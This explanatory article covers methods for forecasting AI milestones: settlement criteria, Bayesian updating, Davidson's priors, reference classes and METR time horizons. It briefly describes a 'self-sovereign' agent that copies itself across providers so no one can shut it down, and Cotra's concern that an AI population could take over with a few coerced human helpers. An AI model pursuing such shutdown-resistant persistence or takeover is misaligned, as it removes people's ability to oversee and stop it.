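# Updating forecasts of AI capability milestones on mixed evidence

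## What a milestone probability says and how evidence changes it

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when AI systems will be able to do particular things. Researchers, company staff, government advisers and hobbyists on forecasting websites make them, and other people use them to decide what to regulate or study. A forecast is usually about a milestone, which is a stated capability with criteria for judging whether an AI system has reached it. The forecaster estimates the probability that this will happen by some date. New evidence might then include a benchmark score, a striking demonstration or a failed trial. The evidence is usually mixed, and the forecaster has to decide how much each piece should change the probability.

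The self-supporting agent is a useful example of a milestone. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a payment account, that carries out long tasks by itself. It is self-supporting if it earns at least its full running costs, including computing, over a stated period without human help. This definition still leaves a good deal open.

### Settlement criteria

Suppose a forecaster gives the self-supporting agent a 10% chance by the end of 2028. That probability means little until someone specifies what would count. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had this problem with a forecasting question about an AI-created song reaching the top 20. It was unclear whether a human composition with an AI voice would qualify, or a song whose lyrics a model drafted and a person then rewrote. The reader's estimates ranged from about 80% to 5%, depending on the judging criteria.

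The *FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting site, compares settlement criteria to a legal contract. Readers should be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether an outcome meets the terms. Metaculus once asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" and could not settle the question, because researchers use the word differently and the criteria didn't define what counted as energy going in and energy coming out. The self-supporting agent raises the same problem over what counts as money coming in and money going out.

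Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, a question on a play-money prediction market, shows how much a question writer has to rule out when defining earnings. The AI could start with no more than $100. Only voluntary transactions counted, which excluded theft by hacking. Trading and gambling were also excluded, because anyone who launches enough agents will get a winner by luck, and a lucky win shows nothing about the ability to run a business. If 100 agents each stake $100 on a fair bet that pays $10,000, each has a 1% chance of winning, and the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

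In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say an agent breaks even if its expected revenue at least covers inference (the cost of running the model), outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. Leaving out one item can change whether the agent appears to break even. Suppose an agent sells $600 of work a month and spends $80 on tools, $60 on a server and $10 on fees (all invented figures). If its developer supplies the model for free, the agent makes a profit of $450. If it must also pay $500 for inference and $150 for failed attempts, it loses $200. A shop would also have to pay for stock and refunds, which the formula does not list.

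Expected revenue is an average over possible outcomes, but a forecast has to be settled on actual receipts, so the length of the period matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent loses money on average but has a 30% chance of a profit each month, independent of other months. Over a year it has a 99% chance of at least one profitable month. It would almost certainly pass a rule that accepts any profitable month, but probably fail one that totals the whole year. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in the loosely defined period of "a few months". Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* fixed the period at 12 months and specified net income.

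Human help is harder to define. Both Manifold questions let the AI hire people and let humans do things that only humans legally can, such as sign contracts. The one based on Suleyman's test required the AI to make the final decisions. It could hire a designer, but it had to judge whether the design was good enough, or at least approve how others would judge it. Qu and colleagues' definition is stricter and allows no ongoing human participation in the agent's operation, so an agent whose owner signs every new contract could fail it but still pass on Manifold.

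A version of the question that can be resolved could ask whether, before January 1, 2029, an agent will complete 12 consecutive months in which its receipts from voluntary sales, excluding trading, gambling and gifts, at least equal its costs. The agent must pay the ordinary customer's price for computing and use its own funds to pay for any human work. The answer is No unless a credible account published by the end of March 2029 shows from the agent's financial records that it met these conditions.

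Metaculus has learned to insist on the last clause. One of its questions was whether any prediction market would cause users to lose at least $1 million. A single news report could have established a Yes, but establishing a No would have required checking the whole industry. When there is no workable way to resolve a question as No, shrewd forecasters notice that it will either resolve Yes or go unscored, and they raise their probabilities for reasons unrelated to how likely the event is.

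### Two meanings of economic self-sufficiency

People use "self-sufficient AI" for two things that lie very far apart. Qu and colleagues have the nearer one in mind. Their self-sovereign agent has four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks, runs programs and uses services without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
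- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different computing providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

The self-supporting agent is a weaker milestone than this. It has to break even without help, which Qu and colleagues place at the second of four levels toward full self-sovereignty. An agent at that level may have plenty of money and still stop running when its hosting company closes its account.

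Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, set out the other meaning in January 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the grid, mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and put up buildings to hold them. Eventually they would need new science as the old sources of materials and energy ran short.

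A self-sovereign agent, by contrast, still depends on people. It rents servers from companies they run, uses electricity they supply, and earns its money from human customers. It is self-sufficient in roughly the sense that a freelance illustrator is, because it earns enough to cover its expenses. Evidence about one milestone may therefore be almost irrelevant to the other. If an agent sold web designs at a profit for a year, that would be strong evidence about the self-supporting milestone but very weak evidence about whether robots can maintain a power station.

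Cotra chose such an extreme target partly because milder terms obscure disagreement. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and by early 2026 the writer Dean Ball was saying that one existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, basically qualified. Cotra disagreed, pointing out that it could not yet run a vending machine profitably, but she did not think the argument over the word mattered much. She expected that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast for a self-sufficient population absurd.

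*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses weaker versions of Cotra's milestone that fall between the two meanings. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives dates for the full version that are decades later than hers. One weaker version lets the AI population still need some number of humans, such as a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions. Another version depends on what those humans must know. Skilled chip-plant engineers are hard to replace, whereas people wearing cameras and earpieces could just follow an AI's directions.

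Lee thinks a society of humans directed by AI might be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, but he doesn't accept that a thousand people could sustain it. He argues that even if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there for the other 1%, and that the same is true at a great many other places. Cotra thinks the number of people matters because of takeover risk, since a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough once an AI population needs only hundreds or thousands of people. She also expects a period when nobody can tell how replaceable the last few humans are, so it could be hard to determine whether even this vivid milestone has been reached.

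### Present ability, future ability and observed use

Two people can accept the same criteria for the self-supporting agent and still disagree because they are making different claims. One may mean that today's systems could meet the criteria if someone gave them a fair try. Another may mean that some system will be able to meet them by the end of 2028. A settlement rule that relies on published accounts covers the narrower claim that someone will actually run such an agent and the public will find out.

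Evidence can affect these claims very differently. A failed trial with a 2026 model is strong evidence against present ability but only weak evidence against ability in 2028. A steep fall in the price of computing makes it easier for every later system to break even, but doesn't improve a model's business sense. If large sales platforms banned automated accounts, a year of profitable trading would become less likely, even though models would be as skilled as before. If an owner doesn't disclose a profitable agent, the question is settled as No even though the milestone was reached.

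Suppose there is a 40% chance that a capable system exists by the end of 2028, a 70% chance that someone then runs it for long enough, and an 80% chance that a credible account then appears. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 22%. Two forecasters who agree on these numbers could therefore report 40% and 22%, if one is forecasting only that the system exists and the other that all three events happen.

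Cotra deliberately includes deployment in her milestone. If humans kept building power plants themselves even though AI-run robots could do it, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. She argues that anyone who expects a longer lag has a real disagreement with her about the future, and that a good milestone should make that disagreement clear.

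### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the claim is fixed, probability theory dictates how evidence should change its probability. The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 10% (the probability held before a given piece of evidence) is odds of 1 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule:

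new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a certain kind of demonstration has a 60% chance of appearing if self-supporting agents will arrive by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance if they will not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the demonstration raises odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) to 3 to 9 (25%).

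Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 100 situations like this one. The claim is true in 10 of them, and the demonstration appears in 6 of those. The claim is false in the other 90, and the demonstration appears in 18 of those. The demonstration therefore appears in 24 situations, and the claim is true in 6 of them, or a quarter.

Only the ratio matters. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, describes a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. That is also a ratio of 3, though both percentages are higher than in the demonstration example. With prior odds of 1 to 4, a positive result gives 3 to 4, or about 43%. How far a given ratio moves a probability depends on where the probability started:

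| Prior | After a ratio of 1/3 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 91% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The same rule applies to mixed evidence, with the odds multiplied by each likelihood ratio in turn. A demonstration with a ratio of 3 raises odds of 1:9 to 1:3, and a later failed trial with a ratio of 1/2 lowers them to 1:6, a probability of about 14%. This works only if the second ratio accounts for what the demonstration already revealed.

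The rule also applies when evidence that could have appeared doesn't. In the illustrative case, the demonstration fails to appear 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. The average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of seeing the demonstration (24%) and of not seeing it (76%), is exactly the original 10%. A forecaster who expects to revise only upward has therefore started too low, and one who would raise the forecast on seeing the demonstration must lower it, at least a little, if the demonstration could have appeared and didn't.

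### Imagining the world in which the claim is false

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio is easy. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the ratio's denominator, the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim were false. *Bayes' Theorem* notes that people with quite different priors can often agree on how well a claim predicts the evidence, particularly when an experiment has known error rates, but news about AI rarely comes with them.

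*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay from the online community around Bayesian reasoning, proposes that forming a likelihood ratio requires a person to "mentally inhabit" each possible world, including the one that seems unlikely, in enough detail to work out what else would be happening there. This takes no effort for a biased coin or a sick patient, but it is hard for rival accounts of where AI is heading. As a minimum, the essay suggests being able to state opposing views well enough that their holders would recognise them.

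How far an announcement should move a forecast depends partly on how likely the announcement would be if the milestone were not coming. Suppose a start-up announces that its agent made $5,000 last month, and the chance of such an announcement is 60% if self-supporting agents are coming by the end of 2028. A forecaster who assumes that agents otherwise simply don't work may put the chance at 5% if they are not coming. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises a 10% prior to 57%. But even without self-supporting agents, there would be start-ups looking for investors, free computing credits, staff who quietly fix the agent's mistakes, and hundreds of failed agents that nobody announces. If a second forecaster takes these into account and puts the chance at 50%, the ratio is 1.2 and the 10% prior rises only to 12%.

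There are usually several ways a milestone can be missed, too. Agents may stay too unreliable (50% of the cases where the milestone is missed, with a 10% chance of the announcement). They may become competent, but competition may push their earnings below the cost of computing (30% of cases, 40% chance). Or platforms may shut them out (20% of cases, 30% chance). The weighted average chance of the announcement is 23%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. All these numbers are invented, but writing them down lets people dispute each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so a forecaster has to identify the competitors before judging whether the evidence has undermined them.

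Such figures are guesses, but *Inductive Logic* allows for bounds where exact values are out of reach. If the probability of seeing the announcement when the hypothesis is false lies between 15% and 40%, the likelihood ratio lies between 1.5 and 4, and a 10% prior rises to between 14% and 31%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the prior and well below certainty. The essay on updating goes further and attributes most of the benefit to the discipline of the process, and less to the final number.

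Cotra and Lee, for example, imagine the alternatives differently. Both would watch how many humanoid robots factories produce and how good the robots become, but they disagree about specialised machines. Suppose robotics advances quickly over the next few years but few of the robots are humanoid. Lee would take that as a sign that humans will keep an essential role, because he expects a world in which fixed machines do 95% to 99% of a job and people do the rest. Cotra would look at whether automation of any kind was taking over more of the work behind AI, much of which she thinks specialised robots could do. The same factory statistics could therefore push their forecasts in opposite directions, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

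### Probabilities over dates

A probability for a single deadline leaves out much of what a forecaster believes. A fuller forecast spreads probability over all the dates on which the milestone might arrive, and over the possibility that it never does. For the self-supporting agent, an illustrative forecast might put 25% on arrival by the end of 2028, 35% on arrival from 2029 to 2035, and 40% on later or never. The cumulative probability of arrival cannot fall as the deadline moves later. Here it rises from 25% at the end of 2028 to 60% at the end of 2035. The median, the date by which it reaches 50%, is in the early 2030s.

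People often quote only the median, but two forecasters can share a median of 2032 while one gives a 2% chance that the milestone arrives in the next two years and the other gives 30%. That difference matters greatly to anyone writing rules now. An average arrival date also has no meaning if the milestone may never arrive. Lee, who gives a 10 or 20% chance that a self-sufficient AI population never arrives, can still state a median. To handle the far end of the range, Metaculus lets a date question resolve as later than its last date, as happened when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster had not flown before the upper bound of March 29, 2022.

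New evidence changes the probability of each period in such a distribution by a different amount. For example, a new demonstration might have a 60% chance of appearing by now if the milestone is due by the end of 2028, 30% if it is due between 2029 and 2035, and 20% if it comes later or never. If the demonstration does appear, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each period by the corresponding chance, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The near period rises from 25% to 45%, the middle period falls from 35% to 31%, and "later or never" falls from 40% to 24%. The middle period loses probability even though the news was good, because the demonstration was twice as likely if the milestone is due by the end of 2028.

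### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance and it arrives, that one event cannot show whether the forecast was wrong. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is whether things given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, things given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) published such a comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. Rain fell in only half the cases where the forecast probability was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since rain came more often as the stated probability rose, but the probabilities needed adjusting.

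Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 30% every morning without checking the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that also rewards distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant 30% would have scored 0.42 on the same days.

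Forecasters also get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the self-supporting agent has a 25% chance of arriving by the deadline. Reporting 25% gives a squared error of 0.75², or 0.5625, if the milestone arrives and 0.25², or 0.0625, if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625, or 0.1875. Reporting 10% to seem cautious raises the expected score to 0.21, and reporting 0% or 50% raises it to 0.25.

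Forecasting scores can separate good forecasters from lucky ones only after many questions have been settled. If events given a 60% chance happen 70% of the time, it takes about 84 independent questions for that ten-point gap to reach two standard errors, a customary threshold for ruling out chance. Daily rain forecasts produce 84 questions in a season. AI milestones are scarcer, and they are far from independent because one technical advance can settle several of them at once.

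## Base rates and what years without success imply

Forecasters use Bayes' rule to update a prior on new evidence, but they need a prior to start with. It usually comes from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose 30 of the last 100 cafés to open in a city closed within a year. Someone who knows nothing else about a new café there can give it a 30% chance of closing in its first year.

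When AI has failed every attempt at a milestone, the observed success rate is zero. A forecaster who uses that rate as a prior can never raise it, however good the later evidence is, because Bayes' rule can only multiply the prior odds, which are zero. The forecaster therefore needs a way to get a small positive probability from a record that contains only failures.

### Laplace's rule of succession

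The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse of this problem, which was to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that, before any observations, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. If p is the unknown chance of success on each trial, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next trial fails, given that n have failed already, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That leaves:

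chance of success on the next trial = 1/(n + 2)

Epoch AI's illustrated guide *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) derives the same formula by adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. After n real failures, the record then contains one success in n + 2 trials.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 65 years without success, the rule gives a 1/67 chance of AGI in the following year, or about 1.5%. Over the next 16 years, the chance is 1 − 66/82, or about 19.5%.

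Davidson did not believe this number. With no failures yet, the rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Large research projects almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Using two-year trials lowers the chance within the first ten years to 83%, and using one-month trials raises it to 99%.

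### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the trials but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes without argument:

- First-trial probability: the chance that the very first trial succeeds, written 1/N. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- Virtual successes: the number of imaginary successes, v, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses 1.
- Start of the period: the date from which failures count as evidence.
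- Definition of a trial: a calendar year, say, or a fixed increase in research or computing.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). With one virtual success this is 1/(N + n), so the chance of failing is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). To get the chance of failing m more times, one multiplies m such fractions together. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves a short formula:

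chance of success within the next m trials = 1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 19.5% chance of success in the next 16 years after 65 years of failure. Setting it to 300, Davidson's preferred value for calendar years, gives 1 − 364/380, or 4.2%. He called the result a "semi-informative" prior because he chose N using common sense and history, but no information about how AI systems work.

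With one virtual success, the chance of succeeding within the first N − 1 trials is 50%. Someone who chooses N = 300 is therefore saying that, in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

A long record of failure can have little effect on a forecast if the forecaster already expected a long wait. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12, but if the first estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because ten dry days were what the traveller expected. Similarly, 65 years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/67 for someone using Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/365 for someone who expected a longer wait. Failure to date therefore counts against an expectation of quick success, but it gives little support to a near-zero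 forecast, which has to come mostly from having expected a very long wait from the beginning.

The number of virtual successes represents confidence in the original estimate. If that estimate is a 1/100 chance per year, fifty years of failure reduce the next year's chance to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with 0.1. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was an overreaction, since fifty failures are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. He preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

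An earlier start date lowers the forecast much less if years are weighted by economic growth than if they all count equally. Someone could argue that the count should start in 5000 BC because people have been trying to automate their work since then. With N = 100, moving the start from 1956 to 5000 BC cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22% if a year of ancient history counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by economic growth, the whole period before 1956 amounted to only 220 trials, and the chance was 4%.

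### What counts as a trial

Because the passing of a year doesn't by itself produce AGI, Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had done. He treated his calendar-year estimate as assuming growth of 4.3% a year, the average for the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11% a year, so trials were happening faster than assumed, and his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. It rose to 15% when he instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run, because computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it.

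In March 2021, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, averaging over these definitions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI was impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered the 8% to 4.6%. He deliberately limited the evidence for these estimates to what someone isolated since 1956 would know if they had heard each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. A forecaster who starts from these estimates at the end of 2026 still has to update on everything AI systems have done.

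The same calculation applies to the self-supporting agent. If the stated period is one month, serious attempts began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and none had succeeded by the end of November 2026, there were 45 failed months. With N = 100, the chance of success in the next 12 months is 1 − 144/156, or 7.7%. All the inputs in this example are illustrative.

To count by model releases instead, the forecaster has to convert N. A value of 100 months meant an even chance of success within 99 months. If the forecaster had expected a major release every three months, that would be 33 releases, so N becomes 34. Similarly, if the forecaster had expected the computing used for the largest training run to double every nine months, 99 months would contain 11 doublings, and N becomes 12. Progress at exactly those rates would give 7.7% on every count. The answers differ when the real pace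 is different:

| Trial | N | Failures so far | Trials in the next 12 months | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 100 | 45 | 12 | 7.7% |
| Model release | 34 | 20 | 10 | 16% |
| Doubling of computing, growth speeds up | 12 | 9 | 3 | 13% |
| Doubling of computing, growth slows down | 12 | 9 | 1 | 4.8% |

For this milestone, it is probably better to count model releases than months. If the models don't change, an agent that fails in May will probably fail in June for the same reasons, so the second month adds little evidence. Similarly, a hundred shops run by copies of one model are closer to one trial than to a hundred. But releases vary a lot in size, and the milestone depends on the price of computing as well as on skill, so no single count captures all the evidence.

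Mathematics provided an example of the problem in 2026. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after they are proposed. Davidson had used a resolution rate of about 1 in 170 a year for such conjectures. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

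Both were Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions of which six were open at the start of the year. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least two being resolved in the same year was about 1 in 2,000. But that rate came from a time when only humans worked on conjectures. Once AI joined in, far more effort went into mathematics each year, so the old rate per calendar year was no longer much of a guide.

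### The hope function

In Davidson's model, every failure makes success on the next trial less likely, but in other situations failure makes it more likely. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. The students had to say how the probabilities change with each empty drawer.

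An easy way to find the answer is to imagine that the 20% chance of the letter being elsewhere is two more drawers, both locked. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After seven of the eight unlocked drawers have proved empty, three drawers remain, of which one is unlocked. The chance that the letter is in the desk at all has fallen to 1/3, and the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 1/3:

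| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

For other starting values, let L be the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, d the number of drawers and i the number already searched without finding it. The chance that it is in the next drawer is L/(d − iL), and the chance that it is in the desk is d − i times as large.

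Most people find this hard. Of the 61 students Falk and colleagues tested, only 12 saw that the chance for the desk falls while the chance for the next drawer rises, and none worked out the right numbers. A common mistake was to hold one of the probabilities constant; some students insisted that the letter had an 80% chance of being in the desk however many drawers were empty. When the researchers drew the two locked drawers, 18 of another 54 students got the numbers right. But none of the 54 then solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running.

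Waiting for an AI milestone is like waiting for a bus, in that a long wait can make it more likely to arrive soon but less likely to arrive at all. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 gives the self-supporting agent an 80% chance of arriving within eight years, spread evenly over them, and a 20% chance of never arriving. After 45 months without success, the chance that it ever arrives has fallen to 68%, but the chance for the next 12 months has risen from 10% to 16%. Both changes follow from the original forecast, though critics sometimes treat this kind of update as an excuse for a failed prediction. A forecaster who kept the overall figure at 80% would be ignoring the evidence from those 45 months.

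The result depends heavily on the first forecaster's eight-year limit. A second forecaster might also start with a 20% chance that the agent never arrives, but otherwise use Davidson's formula with N = 100 months. This forecaster's chance for the first 12 months is 8.6%, close to the first forecaster's 10%. After the same 45 failed months, the chance of the agent ever arriving is 73%, and the chance for the next 12 months has fallen to 5.6%. Both forecasters have followed Bayes' rule correctly. Their forecasts differ because the first has used up almost half of the period in which success could come, while the second has no such limit and takes each failure as a sign that the task is harder than it looked.

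A forecaster who calls the milestone "due" therefore needs a reason to believe in an end point. If the cost of running an agent has fallen steadily and is close to what agents earn, that might be such a reason. Davidson advised against using his method when there is good evidence of an end point, because it puts too much probability near the start. Suppose someone knows that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ computing operations in training and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial, his formula puts the chance of AGI by 10²³ operations above 50%. He recommended spreading the probability evenly over the powers of ten instead.

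His method is also less useful when a milestone has visible precursors. A large city on Mars would not appear without years of warning, so the number of past years without one is of little use in forecasting next year. The 12-month version of the self-supporting agent also has a precursor, because any agent that completes its year by the end of November 2027 must already be in business at the start of December 2026. If a thorough search then finds no promising candidate, the chance of success by the end of November 2027 is close to zero, even though the formula might give several percent.

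### Choosing the reference class

The formula is most sensitive to N, and N depends on which past cases the forecaster considers comparable. A self-supporting agent could be compared with computer programs that have learned to do a paid task, with small online businesses started by beginners, or with past promises of full automation. If N were 20, 100 and 400 months for those classes (invented values), the chance of success in the next 12 months would be 16%, 7.7% and 2.6%, respectively.

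Davidson dealt with this by using four reference classes for AGI and asking what each implied for the chance of success in the first year:

| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
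| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class he trusted most contained 11 advances with a median completion time of 75 years. He found them by looking at successful fields, which makes research look easier than it is, and he tried to correct for that in his cautious estimate. He used the technologies of 2020 to check for optimism, because if scientists are working on ten transformative technologies, a high yearly chance for each would imply a rate of upheaval that hardly anyone expects. The conjectures had the best data, but proving a theorem seemed to him least like building AGI. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 by judgement,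 without a formula to combine the arguments.

People often call this kind of reasoning "the outside view". In its original sense, the outside view ignores the details of a case and looks at how similar cases (the reference class) turned out, while the inside view works from the details. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the phrase. He had heard it applied to extrapolating trends, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He had also heard one of Cotra's forecasting models called both an outside view and an inside view. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

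Kokotajlo thought each of these methods had its place. Studies had shown that reference classes improve certain forecasts, and he objected that people were treating this as support for methods the studies had not tested. "On the outside view, this is unlikely" sounds like a report of data, but the speaker may only mean that the idea seems weird. He wanted people to name the method they were using. Others can then ask, for example, which cases the speaker has counted or which experts the speaker trusts.

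Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed about the problem but doubted the solution. He predicted that people would call everything "reference class forecasting", choose the class that gave the answer they wanted, and accuse anyone who disagreed of ignoring the evidence. He proposed that an argument is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. In the experiments where reference classes did well, he said, the new case was of the same kind as the old ones, as when people predict how late they will finish their Christmas shopping from how late they finished in earlier years.

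One reply was that even the Christmas example requires judgement, because someone has to decide that this year resembles the last ten, and whether to count ten years or a whole adult life. On this view, AI forecasting differs only in how much judgement it requires. That seems right, but it requires much more. Yudkowsky's test also has a weakness, because a class of very different cases passes it easily. AGI fits well enough among the 11 technologies on Davidson's list, but they vary so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them.

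Others defended the phrase "outside view". One critic said that, in their experience, speakers usually made clear which comparison they meant. This critic thought the problem was the word "the", which suggests that a question has only one outside view, and worried that people who gave up weak comparisons would replace them with something worse, such as detailed stories about how AI will develop. Another reader found the phrase useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo answered that good evidence existed only for the narrow, original method, and that nobody had shown that people undervalue the other things called the outside view. He also pointed out that engineers put people on the Moon by understanding how rockets work, without a reference class of earlier landings.

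A forecaster can meet most of these objections by saying "an outside view" and then naming the cases. Readers can then see that the invented N = 100 for the self-supporting agent rests on, say, beginners' online shops, and can argue that an agent that can run a thousand shops at once doesn't belong among them. Using several classes also shows how much the answer depends on the choice of class, but it cannot show whether forecasts made this way come true at the stated rates. Davidson suggested testing his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but left that work for later.

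## Benchmark trends and the models built on them

Davidson's estimates leave out everything that AI systems have done. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, supplies some of that information. If the best score has risen steadily for years, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a level that seems high enough for the milestone. The forecaster has to choose a measure, fit its growth, pick the level, and include the uncertainty from each step in the forecast date. The choice of level can change the date more than the fit does.

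### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of AI agents start from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes that assessment, then criticises the tasks' realism.

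METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

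log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for more able models, and β is how quickly success falls off with length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. With an illustrative β of 0.7, it is about a quarter as long.

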